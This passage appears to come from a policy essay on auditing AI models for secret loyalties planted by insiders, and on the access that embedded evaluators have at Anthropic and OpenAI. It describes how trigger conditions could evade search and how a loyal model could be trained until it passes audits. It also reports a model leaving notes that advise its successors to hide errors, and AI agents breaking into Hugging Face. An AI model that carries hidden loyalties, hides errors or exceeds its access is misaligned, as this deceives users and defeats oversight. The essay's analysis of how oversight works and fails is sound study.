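But an auditor must also find the condition. Lamerton and Roger propose testing every pair of principal and condition, but judge that even a moderately broad search would take a prohibitive amount of computing. The amount depends mainly on the conditions. Suppose each pair needs 20 conversations of 20,000 tokens, and both the tested model and the AI auditor have 100 billion active parameters. Each conversation then takes about 20 seconds on one chip. Testing 25 principals under 100 conditions would take about 280 chip-hours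 and cost $560, which any regulator could afford.

But conditions can be combined, and the loyalty in the study depended on both the user's views and who would benefit. If a condition could be any three of 50 features of a conversation, there would be 19,600 conditions. Testing 25 principals would then cost about $109,000, and testing 2,000 would cost $8.7 million. Repeating the larger search after every weekly update would cost more than $450 million a year. The correct condition might not be among the 19,600. Even the cheaper search would produce 4,900 false leads if it had an error rate of 1% across its 490,000 pairs of principal and condition.

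A second reason for optimism is that rival companies' models can be used to check one another. One person probably couldn't tamper with several companies' models, so if one model gives advice that favours an executive, the others should give different advice. The check is less reliable for accidental misalignment, which might affect all the models because companies train them in similar ways. It would be useful for important work, such as reviewing a government's code or drafting a policy. It would be less useful for finding a narrow loyalty, since the models would have to be working on the same task when the condition that triggers the loyalty arose, and capable models often give different answers for innocent reasons. It would also be weak if one company were far ahead of its rivals, or if the loyal model worked only on the company's internal research.

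An attacker may also leave instructions. Someone who directs an AI agent to prepare the job has to tell it what the model should be loyal to, and that message is much easier to understand than the model's weights. The attacker also has to test the loyalty, which creates more transcripts. But accidental misalignment can leave written evidence too. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. People at Anthropic read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts its monitors flag, so an attacker's instructions could easily go unread.

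The main weakness of the argument is that a secret loyalty is designed to escape detection. Emergent misalignment was easy to find because it showed up in answers to ordinary questions. An insider can test a loyal model against known audits and keep training it until it passes. A secret loyalty is probably easier to find than accidental misalignment when investigators already have a suspect, a suspicious conversation in the data or an unexplained change to the weights, but without such a lead it may well be harder.

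### What embedded evaluators may see

Outside auditors have rarely had the access these methods need. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently auditors often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, which left them with nothing to compare it to.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators among its staff, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman as promising "employee-like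 access".

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the METR team has company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The article also reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

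OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of what they may receive, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But each assessor gets only what it and OpenAI agree its evaluation needs. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out their separate tasks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its work will last six weeks.

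| Evaluator | What it examines | Published access | Published limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Close to an employee's | Some categories of information removed from reports |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant data and code, RL results | Agreed models and periods, and staff chosen by OpenAI |
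| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest RL run, and the company's monitors | For the RL run: checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests of alignment after post-training | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | "Deep access", not defined further | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

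Apollo Research's access comes closest to what a before-and-after comparison needs, since its team of six can query intermediate checkpoints and see relevant training data. However, Apollo investigates whether models work against their developer's intentions. That would cover a loyalty inserted by a rogue engineer, but less clearly one ordered by the chief executive, since the model might then be doing what its developer intended.

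The rules for talking to staff matter most in that case, because an executive would probably need helpers. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Boise State Public Radio reports that an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list can approach Apollo Research, but Apollo then has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. The station also quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

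OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which gives outsiders at least a hint of where to look. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's September promise.

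Financial ties can also make an evaluator less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports. An evaluator with other business at stake may hesitate to accuse its client's chief executive.

Even evaluators with good access need time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site investigating. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Unlike these investigators, who knew which incident to examine, an evaluator looking for a secret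 loyalty may not know that there is anything to find.

METR's new alignment assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest RL run to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample its checkpoints, so it could plausibly find a loyalty that the run had instilled. But if an insider fine-tuned the finished model for three hours, the assessment wouldn't cover that job, because OpenAI chose which run METR would examine based on size.
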